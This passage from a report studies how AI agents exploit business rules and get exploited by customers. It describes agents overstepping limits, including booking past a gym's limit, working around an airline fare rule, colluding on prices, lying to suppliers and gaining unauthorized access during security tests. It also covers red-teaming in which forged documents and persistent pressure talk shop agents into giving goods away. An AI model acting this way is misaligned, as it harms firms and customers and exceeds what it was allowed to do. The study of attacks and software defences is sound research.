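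That remark also shows that the model recognised that it was in a simulation, which makes the results harder to apply to real firms. Fable 5 reasoned in one case that it could skip a payment because the customers were part of the simulation. A model that reasons this way might treat real customers better. But Opus 4.8 sometimes declined to collude because the simulation might punish it, and such a model might behave worse where it expected nobody to be checking.

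### Real websites and newer models

Some evidence now comes from real websites rather than simulations. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on such sites during evaluations and internal use, usually by working around a restriction instead of stopping. The company described the impact as minimal but suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

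An earlier disclosure is less informative about p. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published in July, describes Claude models that reached the internet during security tests and gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations. Unlike a shopping agent that finds a faulty coupon, those models were taking tests of their cybersecurity skills, so the incidents mainly show models applying those skills to the wrong targets.

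Newer models may behave differently, but there is little public evidence about them. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports less of this behavior in the model, which Anthropic released in November. Breaking out of a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what a model can reach, resembles ignoring a booking limit in some ways, but a sandbox is an explicit barrier, whereas a shop's rules often go unstated. Andon Labs does not appear to have published a comparable account of how Mythos 5.2 or its sister model, Fable 5.2, runs a vending business. The shift from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 is a reason not to assume that each new model will improve on the last.

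### Three explanations

The agents may have been trying to help. The gym agent got its user into classes, and Opus 4.5 used two workarounds to an airline's fare rule to benefit customers. Before releasing Opus 4.6, Anthropic had seen signs that it took too much initiative. The model's system card, as quoted by The Hacker News, mentions "overly agentic behavior in computer-use settings", and TechRepublic explains that the model sometimes took risky actions without asking permission. In a difficult test of harmless requests, Opus 4.6 also refused only 0.04%, compared with 0.83% for Opus 4.5 and 8.50% for Sonnet 4.5. A model that rarely refuses is more useful, but it may also be less likely to stop and ask. Both tendencies appeared in Opus 4.6, but that doesn't show that one caused the other.

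Helpfulness explains the vending results less well. The models withheld money from their customers and lied to their suppliers, and the only benefit was a higher bank balance. The gym agent also did not help Andrew in the way he wanted, since he asked it to reverse the cancellation as soon as he heard about it.

Training for success would explain both kinds of case. Developers reward a model for completing tasks, and it may learn to complete them by whatever means work. Andon Labs favours this explanation, arguing that models misbehave if training rewards them for it and then rationalize what they do. The SocioHack experiments support part of the argument, because practice at exploiting one set of rules made a model better at exploiting others. The changes between successive Claude models also suggest that p depends on how a developer trains a model and does not simply rise with capability.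 However, outsiders can't tell which change in training made Opus 4.8 milder or Fable 5 more collusive. Fable 5 also finished behind both of its rivals in the Arena despite colluding, though a habit that worked in training could persist where it no longer does.

The last explanation is that the agents did not know where the limits were. ASD lists ambiguous instructions, poorly enforced boundaries and over-optimization among the causes of unexpected actions. An agent that works through an API may never see the notice on the website, and if the server accepts a booking for October, the agent has no sign that the gym would object. The strongest support comes from the airline test, where Opus 4.5 stopped using the detours once Anthropic rewrote the policy to state its purpose. Unlike the other evidence, this test changed the limit itself and left everything else largely the same.

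But unclear limits don't explain every case. Several of Aikido's prompts mentioned the seven-day restriction, and the agent still booked past it in all but one run. It might have seen the restriction as a quirk of the website rather than a rule the gym cared about. That explanation doesn't fit Fable 5, which had already called price-fixing illegal when it considered proposing it.

### An experiment to tell them apart

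Researchers could distinguish between these three explanations by using a mock booking site like Aikido's and changing one feature at a time. They could start with the missing comparison, in which a user asks for a class without mentioning the API or the limit. The explanations imply different answers about how often the agent would then use the loophole.

| Change to the test | If the cause is helpfulness | If the cause is training for success | If the cause is unclear limits |
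|---|---|---|---|
| The gym tells the agent the limit and the reason for it | Little change | Little change | Large fall |
| The user would rather miss a class than break a rule | Large fall | Little change | Little change |
| The model has had more training on scored tasks | Little change | Rise | Little change |

The results would probably be less clear, since there may be more than one cause. For example, a model trained to succeed may also have learned that pleasing the user counts as success. The last comparison requires versions of the same model from different stages of training. Developers rarely release these, but researchers could make their own by training an open model, as Liu and colleagues did with Qwen.

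The experiment would also need many more runs. If an agent received ten plain requests and never used the loophole, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would still extend to about 31%. With no exploits in 100 runs, it would extend to just under 4%. Even a 4% rate could be costly for a firm that deals with millions of agents. In each run, the researchers would have to record whether the agent noticed the loophole, to distinguish choosing not to use it from failing to see it.

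A harder problem is that the model may recognise that a mock site is fake. Testing on real websites would avoid this, but an agent could then take strangers' places, as the gym agent reportedly did. Another option is to study errands agents have already carried out. Anthropic found its July incidents by searching the records of past evaluations. Companies that offer shopping or booking agents could search their own records for cases where an agent met a limit, then count how often it stopped.

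## Whether agents acting for firms will be exploited

Firms can also lose money through their own agents. Some people think these agents are easy to exploit because their training rewards pleasing people, and customers can keep asking for as long and as often as they like. The same model also handles every conversation, so a story that works for one customer may work for all of them. Others see these weaknesses as faults of early designs, and expect firms to fix them by letting the model talk to customers while ordinary software decides whether any money moves.

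One of the first famous cases did little damage because the chatbot could only write messages. In December 2023, a visitor to the website of a Chevrolet dealership in Watsonville, California, got its chatbot to agree to sell him a new Tahoe, a large SUV, for $1. The dealership did not sell him the car. A chatbot's promise can still cost a firm money, as happened to Air Canada after its chatbot misstated a refund rule. But an agent that can set prices and issue refunds can lose the firm money immediately.

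### Project Vend

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes an agent with that kind of authority. For about a month in spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with a refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for self-checkout. The model, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack. It was instructed to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

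Customers talked Claudius into numerous discount codes, and it let many others use the codes to lower prices it had already quoted. It also gave away items ranging from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube. One Anthropic employee asked why it offered staff a 25% discount when they made up 99% of its customers. Claudius agreed this was a problem and announced a plan to drop discount codes, but offered them again within days.

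Some of the losses came from Claudius's own carelessness rather than from customer pressure. The steepest came when it bought a large number of metal cubes and priced them below cost, having quoted prices without any research. It also passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that sells online for $15.

The discounts fit the definition of business logic abuse only loosely. Anthropic meant Claudius to make a profit, but no software stopped it from selling at a loss, so the enforced rule was whatever a customer could persuade Claudius to accept. Anthropic suspected that training as a helpful assistant had made the model too willing to grant requests, and expected stronger instructions and better business tools to help.

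Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* (December 2025) describes the company's trial of some of these remedies. Claudius now ran on Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5. It could always see what each item had cost, and it could use payment links to collect money before ordering. A second agent, Seymour Cash, acted as chief executive and set targets. Weeks with a loss largely disappeared. After the chief executive arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half.

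Some of the generosity continued in other forms, as refunds tripled and store credits doubled. The chief executive refused more than a hundred requests for lenient treatment of customers but approved about eight times as many. The chief executive ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots. Anthropic suggests that the business may have started making money in spite of this supervisor. Firms that plan to control one agent by having another copy of it approve refunds could have the same problem.

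Forcing Claudius to follow procedures was among the changes that helped most. It had to look up prices and delivery dates before quoting them, which made prices higher and waits longer but also more realistic. Employees had also grown tired of asking for discounts, so part of the improvement didn't come from the agent. Anthropic had added no new defences against manipulation, and it acknowledged that Claudius remained "a mark" for its more adversarial testers, some of whom tried to buy gold bars below the market price.

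### The newsroom trial

The Wall Street Journal tested both versions in its newsroom for three weeks in late 2025. Joanna Stern, the journalist who stocked the machine, described the trial in an article republished by the Greek newspaper To Vima. The first version, on Sonnet 3.7, followed its rules strictly while only a few of Stern's colleagues could talk to it. Then she opened the chat to nearly 70 journalists, and within days the agent had given away almost all its stock. One reporter exchanged more than 140 messages with it before it gave in. Another cited a company rule that did not exist, and the agent cut every price to zero. It also approved the purchase of a PlayStation 5 and a live fish, and was soon more than $1,000 in the red.

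After a week, the second version took over, with Sonnet 4.5 and the AI chief executive. It rejected price cuts at first, but then a reporter presented forged corporate documents, both agents accepted them, and everything was free again. According to To Vima, Anthropic and Andon Labs thought the long message history might have filled the model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once, and made it lose track of its goals. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team behind the project, also said the model had fewer guardrails than the versions customers use.

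The journalists were trying to break the shop, with their employer's permission and no risk of punishment. Few real customers would send 140 messages to get a free snack. But a human shopkeeper would have ended that conversation much sooner, and a customer who wanted a large refund might think it worth the effort.

By mid-2026 Andon Labs had put agents in charge of whole shops and cafés. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how about 25 Fortune journalists tried to break a newer agent, Vendo, while it bought supplies for a conference. Vendo refused to order firearms or marijuana and rejected a forged letter saying a request had official approval, but it lost track of several orders and recorded purchases it had not made.

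The rejected letter looks like progress since the newsroom trial, but it is weaker evidence about discounts and refunds. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, described the result as a test of whether someone could get illegal goods from an AI. Even the first Claudius turned down orders for sensitive items while it was giving away tungsten cubes. A discount is not harmful in itself, so a model has less reason to be suspicious of someone who asks for one.

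### Customers who press an agent to break policy

Controlled tests give a better idea of how often pressure works, because researchers can put the same requests to several models. For *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents*, Nakash, Kour and colleagues at IBM (2025) adapted τ-bench, the predecessor of the airline test that Opus 4.5 took. They selected 20 airline requests that the written policy forbids and created 30 retail cases in which the agent had to verify the customer's identity first. One language model played the customer and another played the agent. The researchers ran each case four times and counted an attack as successful only if the agent carried out the forbidden action.

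An agent based on GPT-4o broke airline policy in 42.5% of runs when the simulated customer simply asked for what they wanted, and in 70% when the customer had studied the policy and planned a strategy. Given four attempts at each of the 20 cases, the strategic customer succeeded at least once in 17. The retail agent gave in to the strategic customer in only 2.5% of runs. Identity verification in the retail cases is a single clear step, whereas the airline rules depended on facts about the booking that a customer could misstate or leave out.

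Nakash and colleagues also tried to strengthen the agents by changing their instructions. Repeating the relevant parts of the policy before every reply worked best, but the strategic customer, given four attempts at each case, still succeeded at least once in more than 80% of cases. The researchers gave this customer the full policy, which real firms may not publish, and tested models that newer ones have since replaced.

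*TACT-Bench*, a test published in November 2026 by Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, removes both limitations. A simulated customer pressed a retail agent for something its policy explicitly forbids, such as sending a refund to an unapproved destination. The customer couldn't see the policy but had a plausible story and adapted it to the agent's replies. In one version, the customer first made an unrelated honest request, which the agent handled, then made the forbidden one later in the same conversation.

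| Share of conversations the agent failed | Customer improvises | Customer has a prepared story | Prepared story after an honest request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11.76% | 28.19% | 42.15% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 20.26% | 33.56% | 51.31% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22.22% | 35.95% | 50.57% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 16.99% | 42.48% | 66.01% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 28.76% | 47.06% | 63.90% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 22.88% | 48.37% | 63.74% |

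These figures overstate what a dishonest customer would gain. In many cases, once pressure had failed, the simulated customer asked for something the agent was allowed to do, such as refunding to a gift card already on the account. An agent that refused this request also failed, even if it had correctly refused the forbidden one. The benchmark's cases are also all variations on only 17 basic scenarios, with different names, orders and amounts.

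An honest request earlier in the conversation raised the failure rate in every model, by 17 percentage points on average. Conversations of similar length without that request had lower failure rates in the two models that Hashemi Rad and colleagues compared, so length alone does not explain the increase. Showing the agent the whole policy again before the forbidden request, which they tried with GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash, did not eliminate the effect either. They conclude that the first exchange builds trust. Honest customers also often make several requests in one conversation, so a firm can't treat this pattern as a sign of abuse.

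### Shared weaknesses

IBM's figures also bear on the claim that everyone can exploit the same weakness. The 70% success rate amounts to 56 of 80 runs. In the 17 cases where the attack worked at least once, it worked in 56 of 68 runs, or 82%. The 82% figure is somewhat too high as a forecast because it leaves out the cases where the attack never worked, but it suggests that a request that has worked once will usually work again.

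Different models can also share a weakness. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) simulated a market in which agents for customers bought meals and building work from agents for businesses. When several businesses made offers, the customers' agents chose the first to arrive 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and market, and hardly ever chose the third. The researchers put the advantage of a fast reply at 10 to 30 times, although it was about 4.5 times in the mildest case they describe.

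These agents acted for customers, so the experiment provides no direct evidence about refunds. It is relevant to firms whose agents buy supplies, as Claudius did, because such an agent acts as a customer. A supplier could profit from the bias by replying quickly with a worse offer, without lying.

The models differed much more in how they responded to dishonest businesses. Bansal and colleagues gave some businesses false credentials, invented reviews, or descriptions containing hidden instructions. GPT-4o and two small open models often sent their payments to these businesses, while Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. Yet Sonnet 4.5 accepted forged documents in the newsroom a few weeks later. In the simulation the false claims were fixed in advance, whereas the journalists could watch what failed and try something else. The newsroom agent also had fewer guardrails and a much longer message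 history, so the comparison does not isolate the cause.

Uniformity can also help the firm, because a clearer policy takes effect in every conversation at once. One such policy stopped Opus 4.5 from working around the airline's fare rule.

### Letting the model propose and software decide

Leading models already follow policy well when customers are not trying to deceive them. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) at Princeton University uses a cleaned-up version of the airline test, described in its *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, that keeps 26 of the original 50 tasks. Some of the removed tasks had answer keys that contradicted the policy, so an agent could lose marks for obeying it, for example by refusing to cancel a flight that the policy said it could not cancel.

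In mid-2026, the 13 agents in Princeton HAL's *Safety on τ-bench (airline, clean)* had compliance scores from 0.67 to 0.99, where 1 is perfect. The top three scored 0.97 or more but completed only 79% to 83% of the tasks correctly, so most of their errors were not policy violations. However, the simulated customers make ordinary requests, and the failure rates in TACT-Bench suggest that these scores would be lower under pressure.

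People who consider the problem fixable therefore remove the model's ability to issue payments, rather than relying on it to follow instructions. Suppose a customer bought a coat for $70 with a coupon, returned it, and tells the shop's agent that they are owed the list price of $100. Even if the model accepts the claim, it cannot issue the refund itself. It can submit a request that states the order number, the amount and where to send the money.

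Ordinary software receives the request and disregards the conversation. It looks up the order in the shop's own records and checks that the order belongs to this customer, that the return period has not ended and that the warehouse has received the coat. It then compares the amount with the order's history and approves a refund r only if

r + R ≤ P,

where P is what the customer paid for the coat and R is everything the shop has already refunded on it or is about to refund. Here P is $70 and R is zero, so the software rejects the $100 request and tells the model why. The model explains this to the customer and submits a request for $70, which passes.

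Before paying, the software adds the $70 to R. A second request for the same coat then fails, because $70 + $70 is more than $70. If the software handles each order's requests one at a time, two refunds also can't pass together through a race condition. The result no longer depends on how persuasive the customer was or how many messages they exchanged with the agent.

In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) built a system along these lines for simulated airline, retail and telecom agents. They wrote 45 rules in Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs that a computer can check, and proved that the software applies those rules exactly as written. The software can check current records and the order of events, such as whether the agent looked up a booking before cancelling it. It also requires the customer's confirmation to come from a trusted screen, so model output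 stating that the customer agreed does not satisfy the rule.

Agents based on five Qwen models carried out at least 33 forbidden actions without the system and none with it. The share of tasks they completed fell from 72.7% to 68.9% when the software only refused an action. When it also told the agent which rule the action had broken, the share was 70.9%, which Sankar and colleagues found was not a significant change from 72.7%.

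Writing such rules takes expertise, so other researchers have tried to automate it. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) had a language model turn a written policy into rules, which ordinary software then checked and enforced. The share of booking changes that broke the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% in the airline test, and the share of order changes that broke it fell from 30.8% to 6.9% in the retail test. The 66.3% figure depends on a strict reading of the rule that customers must confirm each change. On a looser reading, it was 36.8%. The agents completed at least as many tasks as before.

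The gains from a policy check depend on how often an agent breaks the rules without it. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026) added a check based on the airline policy to two agents. It raised one agent's success rate from 39% to 54% but made no difference to the other, which rarely broke the policy.

Outside checks did much less in TACT-Bench. Hashemi Rad and colleagues tested a check written in ordinary software, which lowered the average failure rate from 39% to 31%, and another that used a second language model to read the conversation, which lowered it to 30%. Opus 4.8 had the lowest failure rate without the checks, and they lowered it by less than three percentage points.

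This is consistent with the airline and retail results, because TACT-Bench measures something different. A conversation could still count as a failure after the software check blocks a forbidden action, because the agent must still complete the permitted one. The check could also miss violations that appear only in the dialogue. For example, a database shows who owns an account, but it may not show whether the customer agreed to what the agent is about to do.

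A check must also stay outside the agent's control. PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026) reports that researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale tested ten leading models, and nine bypassed spending caps set by users.

### Honest customers and hard cases

A useful test of whether agents prevent abuse must include honest requests, because an agent can prevent abuse by refusing everything. *PolicyGuard* (2026), which compares software checks with checks by a second model, divides the 50 original airline tasks into 24 that the agent should refuse and 26 that require it to change something. An agent that always refused would get nearly half of them right without helping any passengers.

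Badly written rules can come close to that. One rule drafted by Yu and colleagues' system required the agent to authenticate the customer before doing anything. Taken literally, it blocked the two lookup tools the agent needed for authentication, so no conversation could proceed. The system caught this error before the rule took effect. Another rule, drafted during development, had no such obvious fault, but when the researchers replayed old conversations, it refused 95.9% of the relevant actions in tasks the agent had completed correctly.

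Tight permissions have a similar drawback. In a separate test of resistance to malicious instructions, Sankar and colleagues let the agents read records but not change them. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but the share of legitimate tasks the agents completed also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. A firm that set up its refund agent this way would lose little to abuse but need people to handle nearly every refund.

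A second model can help check cases that software can't judge, but it adds another source of error. Hashemi Rad and colleagues scored each agent on whether it both refused forbidden requests and served honest customers. The software check raised this score for all six models, by 8.6 points on average. The model-based check raised it by two points on average and slightly lowered it for Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Zhang and colleagues found a similar problem in a test where the check had to interpret free text. When the check enforced mistaken judgements, one agent did worse than it had without help.

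An agent that learns from past cases could also develop bad rules. *MemEvoBench* (2026) illustrates this with invented examples. In one, the agent approves all disputes under 15 to 20 yuan without investigation, which would encourage small false claims. In another, it automatically declines requests for a refund without a return from customers who have sent back more than 15% of their past purchases. This rule would stop some abusers, but it would also punish customers who return a lot of clothes because they don't fit.

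Some cases have no good automatic answer. A traveller whose parent has just died may deserve an exception that is not in the fare rules, and a strict check would refuse it. The firm can send such cases to a person. *FraudBench* (2026), a test in which fraudulent callers press a banking agent, counts escalation as the correct outcome in some tasks. But each escalation takes staff time, and dishonest customers can falsely claim a bereavement.

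### Rules that nobody has written

The two views disagree about which rules customers will exploit. Software can enforce only the rules that someone has written. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, treat the agent as untrusted and check each of its actions against a formal policy and the events that led up to the action. They say their guarantee does not cover unsafe actions that the policy permits.

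Opus 4.5's workarounds for the fare rule show how this could happen. The airline's policy allowed the agent to cancel a booking and to make a new one, so software that examined each action separately would have approved both. A check that tracks earlier actions could forbid the combination, but only if someone at the airline had thought to write that rule, in which case they could also have put it in the agent's instructions.

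Yu and colleagues observed the same limit in a banking test, where attackers planted instructions in text the agent read. The software blocked every payment to the attacker's account, but in eight of 288 runs the agent redirected money to someone the customer had paid before. The software let those payments through because the policy permitted them.

Even a careful translation of a policy into formal rules leaves parts of it out. Sankar and colleagues formalized only the rules that software could enforce by inspecting an action. They also used a language model to check the conversations for breaches of the full written policy. It flagged 9.7% of conversations without the system and 6.5% with it, although no action in the second group broke the formal rules. These figures are approximate because the judging model was one of those being tested and lacked some of the evidence that the software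 used.

Missing facts cause as much trouble as missing rules. Checking the booking record, which shows the fare and whether the passenger bought insurance, would expose many of the false claims in IBM's airline test. But a shop has no record of whether a crab was alive when the buyer opened the box. The buyer who sent AI-generated pictures of dead crabs would pass a check that requires a photograph, an order number and an amount no greater than the purchase price. The shop would need to examine the picture or ask for the crabs back.

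Outside checks should therefore work well against customers who talk an agent into breaking a clear rule, such as by giving a discount that the firm never authorized. Most of what happened in Project Vend and the newsroom was of this kind, and a minimum price in the checkout software would have prevented many of the losses. The checks offer little protection against business logic abuse in the narrow sense. Moving a refund policy from a prompt into code makes the policy consistent, but the code may have the same kind of gap that let KFC's customers reuse refunded vouchers.

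The model's judgement could cover some of those gaps if the firm tells it what each rule is for, as Anthropic did in the airline test. The model should then be allowed to refuse or escalate a request but not to override the software, so a customer who deceives it gains no more than the written rules allow.

### Comparison with human staff

People who work for firms also fall for false stories and make unwise exceptions. The crab seller believed the pictures, and officials at the Massachusetts lottery waived their own sales limit for the syndicates' shops. Firms have long required receipts and a manager's signature for large refunds because they do not expect every clerk to detect every lie. They take the same precaution with an agent when they let it propose refunds but have separate software approve them.

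It is unclear whether human clerks would do better than the agents in these tests, since the published results compare models with each other. Petersson told Fortune that he doubted humans could do much better at running a vending machine, but his company runs shops with AI, and he was describing the whole job rather than resistance to manipulation. A clerk can remember a troublesome customer, ask a colleague or end the conversation, but may be tired, rushed or afraid of a bad review, and may know the policy less well than a model that has it in its instructions.

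Even if people and agents were exploited equally often on average, the losses could be distributed differently. Suppose a false story would fool five of a shop's 100 clerks. If 1,000 customers try it on clerks chosen at random, about 50 will succeed. If one agent handles all 1,000 conversations, the story may fail almost every time or succeed almost every time. If it keeps succeeding, the shop could lose 20 times as much as it would with clerks before anyone noticed, although it could then fix the weakness once instead of retraining its clerks.

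## How the abuse can be detected

A firm can usually close a loophole once it discovers it, so its losses depend heavily on how soon it notices. It can search its rules for gaps, look for abuse among its transactions, or read the records AI agents leave of what they did and why. Researchers and large platforms have published results for rule testing and transaction monitoring, but much less evidence exists about agents' records.

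### Finding the gap before anyone uses it

Firms can prevent losses by finding gaps before anyone exploits them. To find one, a developer can state an invariant, such as "nobody uses a voucher more often than its limit allows", and check whether any set of permitted requests can break it.

In *ACIDRain*, Warszawski and Bailis (2017) detected race conditions in online shops. Their real-world precedent was the March 2014 attack on Flexcoin, a Bitcoin exchange. The attacker sent thousands of simultaneous transfer requests and overdrew one account after another before the balances updated. Flexcoin lost all its stored bitcoins and shut down.

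Such errors rarely appear in ordinary use, because few shops handle enough orders at once. Warszawski and Bailis therefore used each shop's software normally and recorded what it read from and wrote to its database. Their program then worked out what could happen if the same requests overlapped. For example, a log might show a checkout reading how many uses a voucher has left before recording another use. The program can infer from this that a second checkout could read the same number in between, even though the log doesn't show that happening.

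The program turns the log into a graph. Each database operation is a point, and a line joins two operations if they involve the same data and at least one changes it. Certain loops in the graph correspond to outcomes that could not happen if the shop finished each request before starting the next. The program checked each log for loops in under ten seconds, whereas nobody could test every possible timing of the requests.

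A loop shows that timing can affect the result, but it doesn't show whether a customer can profit from it, so the researchers had to supply the rules. They chose three that almost any shop would accept: stock figures match the orders and never fall below zero, no voucher exceeds its limit, and customers pay for everything in their order. Keeping only the warnings about relevant data cut the median number of warnings per application from 726 to 37. The researchers then tried to trigger the errors by hand on their own copies of the software.

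Warszawski and Bailis found 22 flaws in 12 shop applications. Nine affected stock, eight affected vouchers, and five let customers receive goods they had not paid for. Only one application had none. More than 2 million websites used the software, but the researchers did not test any live shops, and some owners may have fixed the flaws. For eight of the 22, they slowed the connection to the database by 200 milliseconds, so those flaws may be harder to exploit in practice.

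Developers had confirmed seven of the flaws by the time the paper appeared. A developer of OpenCart, one of the applications, closed the reports about it and told the researchers to "use your brain!" Developers of Broadleaf, another of the applications, replied to a similar report that they preferred to let simultaneous checkouts use the same voucher, because a failed checkout would annoy customers. The testers and developers disagreed about whether a shop should enforce even a rule as simple as a voucher limit.

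The method also finds flaws only in actions that the log contains, so it can't find a flaw in cancellations if nobody cancels an order during the recording. *Raccoon* (2020) added automatic verification of possible race conditions, a step that took Warszawski and Bailis about two hours per attack. But according to *RACEDB*, by Chen, Kwon and Lee, automated tools still often fall short because an application's logic and its database interact in complicated ways.

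*LogicScan* is meant to find flaws without a person having to state each rule. It relies on the assumption that a program may have a flaw if it lacks a check that most similar programs make. It draws on 43,749 long-running, heavily used smart contracts, selected from 817,772. A language model listed the conditions that each function in these contracts checks before it acts. To examine a new function, the tool retrieves up to five functions with a similar purpose and keeps the conditions that at least half of them check. A language model then looks for those conditions in the new function.

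The paper illustrates this with Euler Finance, a lending service that lost about $197 million in March 2023. One of its functions let users give away tokens that backed their loans but did not check whether enough remained to cover the debt. Another lending contract made that check before allowing a withdrawal, so comparing the two reveals the missing check.

On contracts that attackers had exploited, *LogicScan* found 66 of 70 flawed functions and raised 19 false alarms. Its recall, the share of real flaws it found, was therefore 94.3%. Its precision, the share of its reports that were right, was 77.6%. The F1 score combines the two:

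F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

This gives an F1 score of 85.2%. F1 is low if either precision or recall is low, so a tool can't score well by reporting everything or by reporting only the most obvious flaw. It weights missed flaws and false alarms equally, although a firm may consider one worse than the other. The score fell to 73.7% on contracts from published audits and was 77.7% for both sets combined. A language model used alone scored 28.2% on the exploited contracts, mainly because it raised 192 false alarms.

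About half of the tool's 75 false alarms on the two sets came from contracts that differed from common practice in harmless ways. Similarly, a shop that lets customers combine two discounts does not necessarily have a flaw, even if most shops forbid it.

This method misses rules that nobody has thought of, because the tool can't learn a check that other contracts also lack. A shop's new promotion may likewise have no close equivalent to learn from. The recall figure doesn't measure this weakness, since all 70 flaws were already known. *LogicScan* also examines one call at a time, so it misses flaws that build up over many steps, such as rounding errors that are negligible until an attacker repeats them. A refund loop could be missed in the same way if each purchase and refund looks correct by itself.

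### Finding abuse in the transactions

Transaction monitoring can catch a loophole that no tester foresaw, because people can only gain from it through purchases, claims or bookings that the firm can monitor. The simplest method is reconciliation, in which the firm matches payments against refunds, vouchers and rewards. At DoorDash, comparing delivery payments with completed orders would have revealed orders for which the company had paid hundreds of times. A check for refunds that exceed payments should raise few false alarms once the transactions have settled.

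Reconciliation misses abuse that leaves the accounts balanced. If a checkout wrongly accepts two coupons and charges $55, the shop receives $55 and the payment matches the charge. The firm also has to compare the right records. KFC's two ordering channels held conflicting records of the same voucher, and someone who checked only one might have seen nothing wrong.

Unusual sequences of requests can reveal some of the abuse that reconciliation misses. Wallarm's *Business Logic Abuse Detection*, the documentation for a commercial product, describes a language model that checks a customer's recent requests for missing steps, steps in the wrong order, or complicated steps completed faster than a person could manage. It might flag a customer who confirmed an order without going through payment. But someone at the firm has to write instructions about what to look for, and the documentation gives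 no accuracy figures. A model that reads only the previous five minutes of requests, as in one of Wallarm's examples, would miss a refund loop in which the customer returns the goods a week later.

Large platforms have published better evidence for methods that look for links between accounts. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (He and Loh, 2026) describes a scheme at Grab, a Southeast Asian ride-hailing company, in the second half of 2025. The organizers registered thousands of accounts and used promotion codes to pay for fictitious trips with drivers who were part of the scheme. The fictitious trips make this partly ordinary fraud. Grab could not block every customer who used a code, because only about 16% of them on a sampled day were confirmed fraudsters. The scheme involved far fewer drivers than accounts, so He and Loh scored the drivers rather than the customers.

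For a driver with t trips, s of which used a code, the score is

z = (q − p) / √(p(1 − p)/t), where q = (s + Mp)/(t + M).

Here p is the share of all trips that use a code, and M is the average number of trips per driver. The driver's own share, q, is calculated as though the driver had made M extra trips, with codes used at the overall rate p. This prevents a driver with very few trips from getting a high score by chance. Suppose 10% of all trips use a code and drivers average 100 trips. A driver with two trips, both using codes, scores less than 0.1. A driver with 400 trips, 360 of them using codes, scores 43.

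On the sampled day, a threshold of 10 flagged 84 drivers and 3,650 of their customers. Reviewers had confirmed 91% of those customers as fraudsters, and the method found more than 99% of the known fraudsters. A threshold of 40 raised precision to 93.7% but missed about a tenth of the known fraudsters. It would have left Grab's staff only 59 drivers to review, compared with more than 20,000 customers if every use of a code had triggered an alert.

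These figures come from replaying transactions from the height of the scheme. Grab had reduced the abuse by pausing some promotions before it switched the system on in December 2025. The formula may matter less than the decision to examine drivers, because a simple count of suspicious trips identified the same drivers at the higher threshold.

He and Loh argue that organized abusers can't operate cheaply at large scale while collecting their money in many separate places. Accounts are cheap to create in bulk, but each extra driver or bank account requires an identity check. They acknowledge that the method works less well against small, scattered abuse. It may also work less well where people can collect their gains without such checks, for example by reselling digital goods automatically.

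Abuse at Meituan, a Chinese shopping platform, was closer to the narrow sense because most participants were ordinary customers making real purchases. *PromoGuardian* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2025) studied 315 reported cases involving more than 5,300 people. Some organizers recruited customers to buy subsidized oil, milk or beer for resale, which got around the limit on each account. Others had friends and relatives place orders so that local dealers could collect sales bonuses. Of those involved, 82% had also made purchases unrelated to any promotion in the previous month.

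One detection system links two customers if they bought the same product on the same day and had something else in common, such as a group chat, a coupon or a delivery address. A single shared feature is weak evidence of abuse, since neighbours often use the same shop. Participants in the abuse typically shared three or more features, while most normal customers shared only one. A neural network learns which combinations are suspicious, and the system then treats closely linked customers as suspicious too.

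During a live week in November 2024, the system detected an average of 37,517 abusers a day with a precision of 93.15%. It blocked 72,734 transactions and saved $27,945 a day, or about 38 cents per transaction. At that rate Meituan would save $10.2 million a year, slightly more than the $10 million it estimates it loses, so either the estimate is low or the week was unusual. Li and colleagues judged precision by the platform's own risk rules instead of investigating each customer, so the 93% figure partly measures agreement between two of Meituan's systems.

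In a test on earlier data, the system missed about 30% of the abusers, and 85% of those it missed were in groups of fewer than ten. Most of the honest customers it flagged had bought the same popular products the abusers wanted. *InfDetect* (2020), which covers insurance for the cost of returning goods, also found that most fraud was organized. Shared devices linked the fraudulent accounts better than transactions or friendships did.

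### False alarms and the base rate

Even a detector that seems accurate can be wrong about most of the orders it flags. Suppose a shop receives one million orders, of which 0.5%, or 5,000, are abusive. Its detector catches 90% of the abusive orders and wrongly flags 2% of the honest ones. It flags 4,500 abusive orders and 19,900 honest ones, so only about 18% of the flagged orders are abusive.

The false alarms outnumber the true ones because there are 199 honest orders for every abusive one. For 90% of its flags to be right while it catches the same share of abuse, the detector could wrongly flag only about one honest order in 2,000, or 0.05%. On the earlier data, Li and colleagues estimated that Meituan's system wrongly flagged about 8,400 of more than 5.5 million honest customers, or 0.15%, which is much closer to 0.05% than to 2%.

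The consequences of a false alarm depend on how the firm responds. If staff spent five minutes on each of the 24,400 flags in the example, they would need more than 2,000 hours. If the shop refused the orders automatically, it would turn away 19,900 honest purchases to stop 4,500 abusive ones. It could instead ask for an extra confirmation, though this would do little to stop a customer whose order exploits a gap in the rules. Grab blocks accounts only after a person has reviewed them.

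### When agents do the shopping

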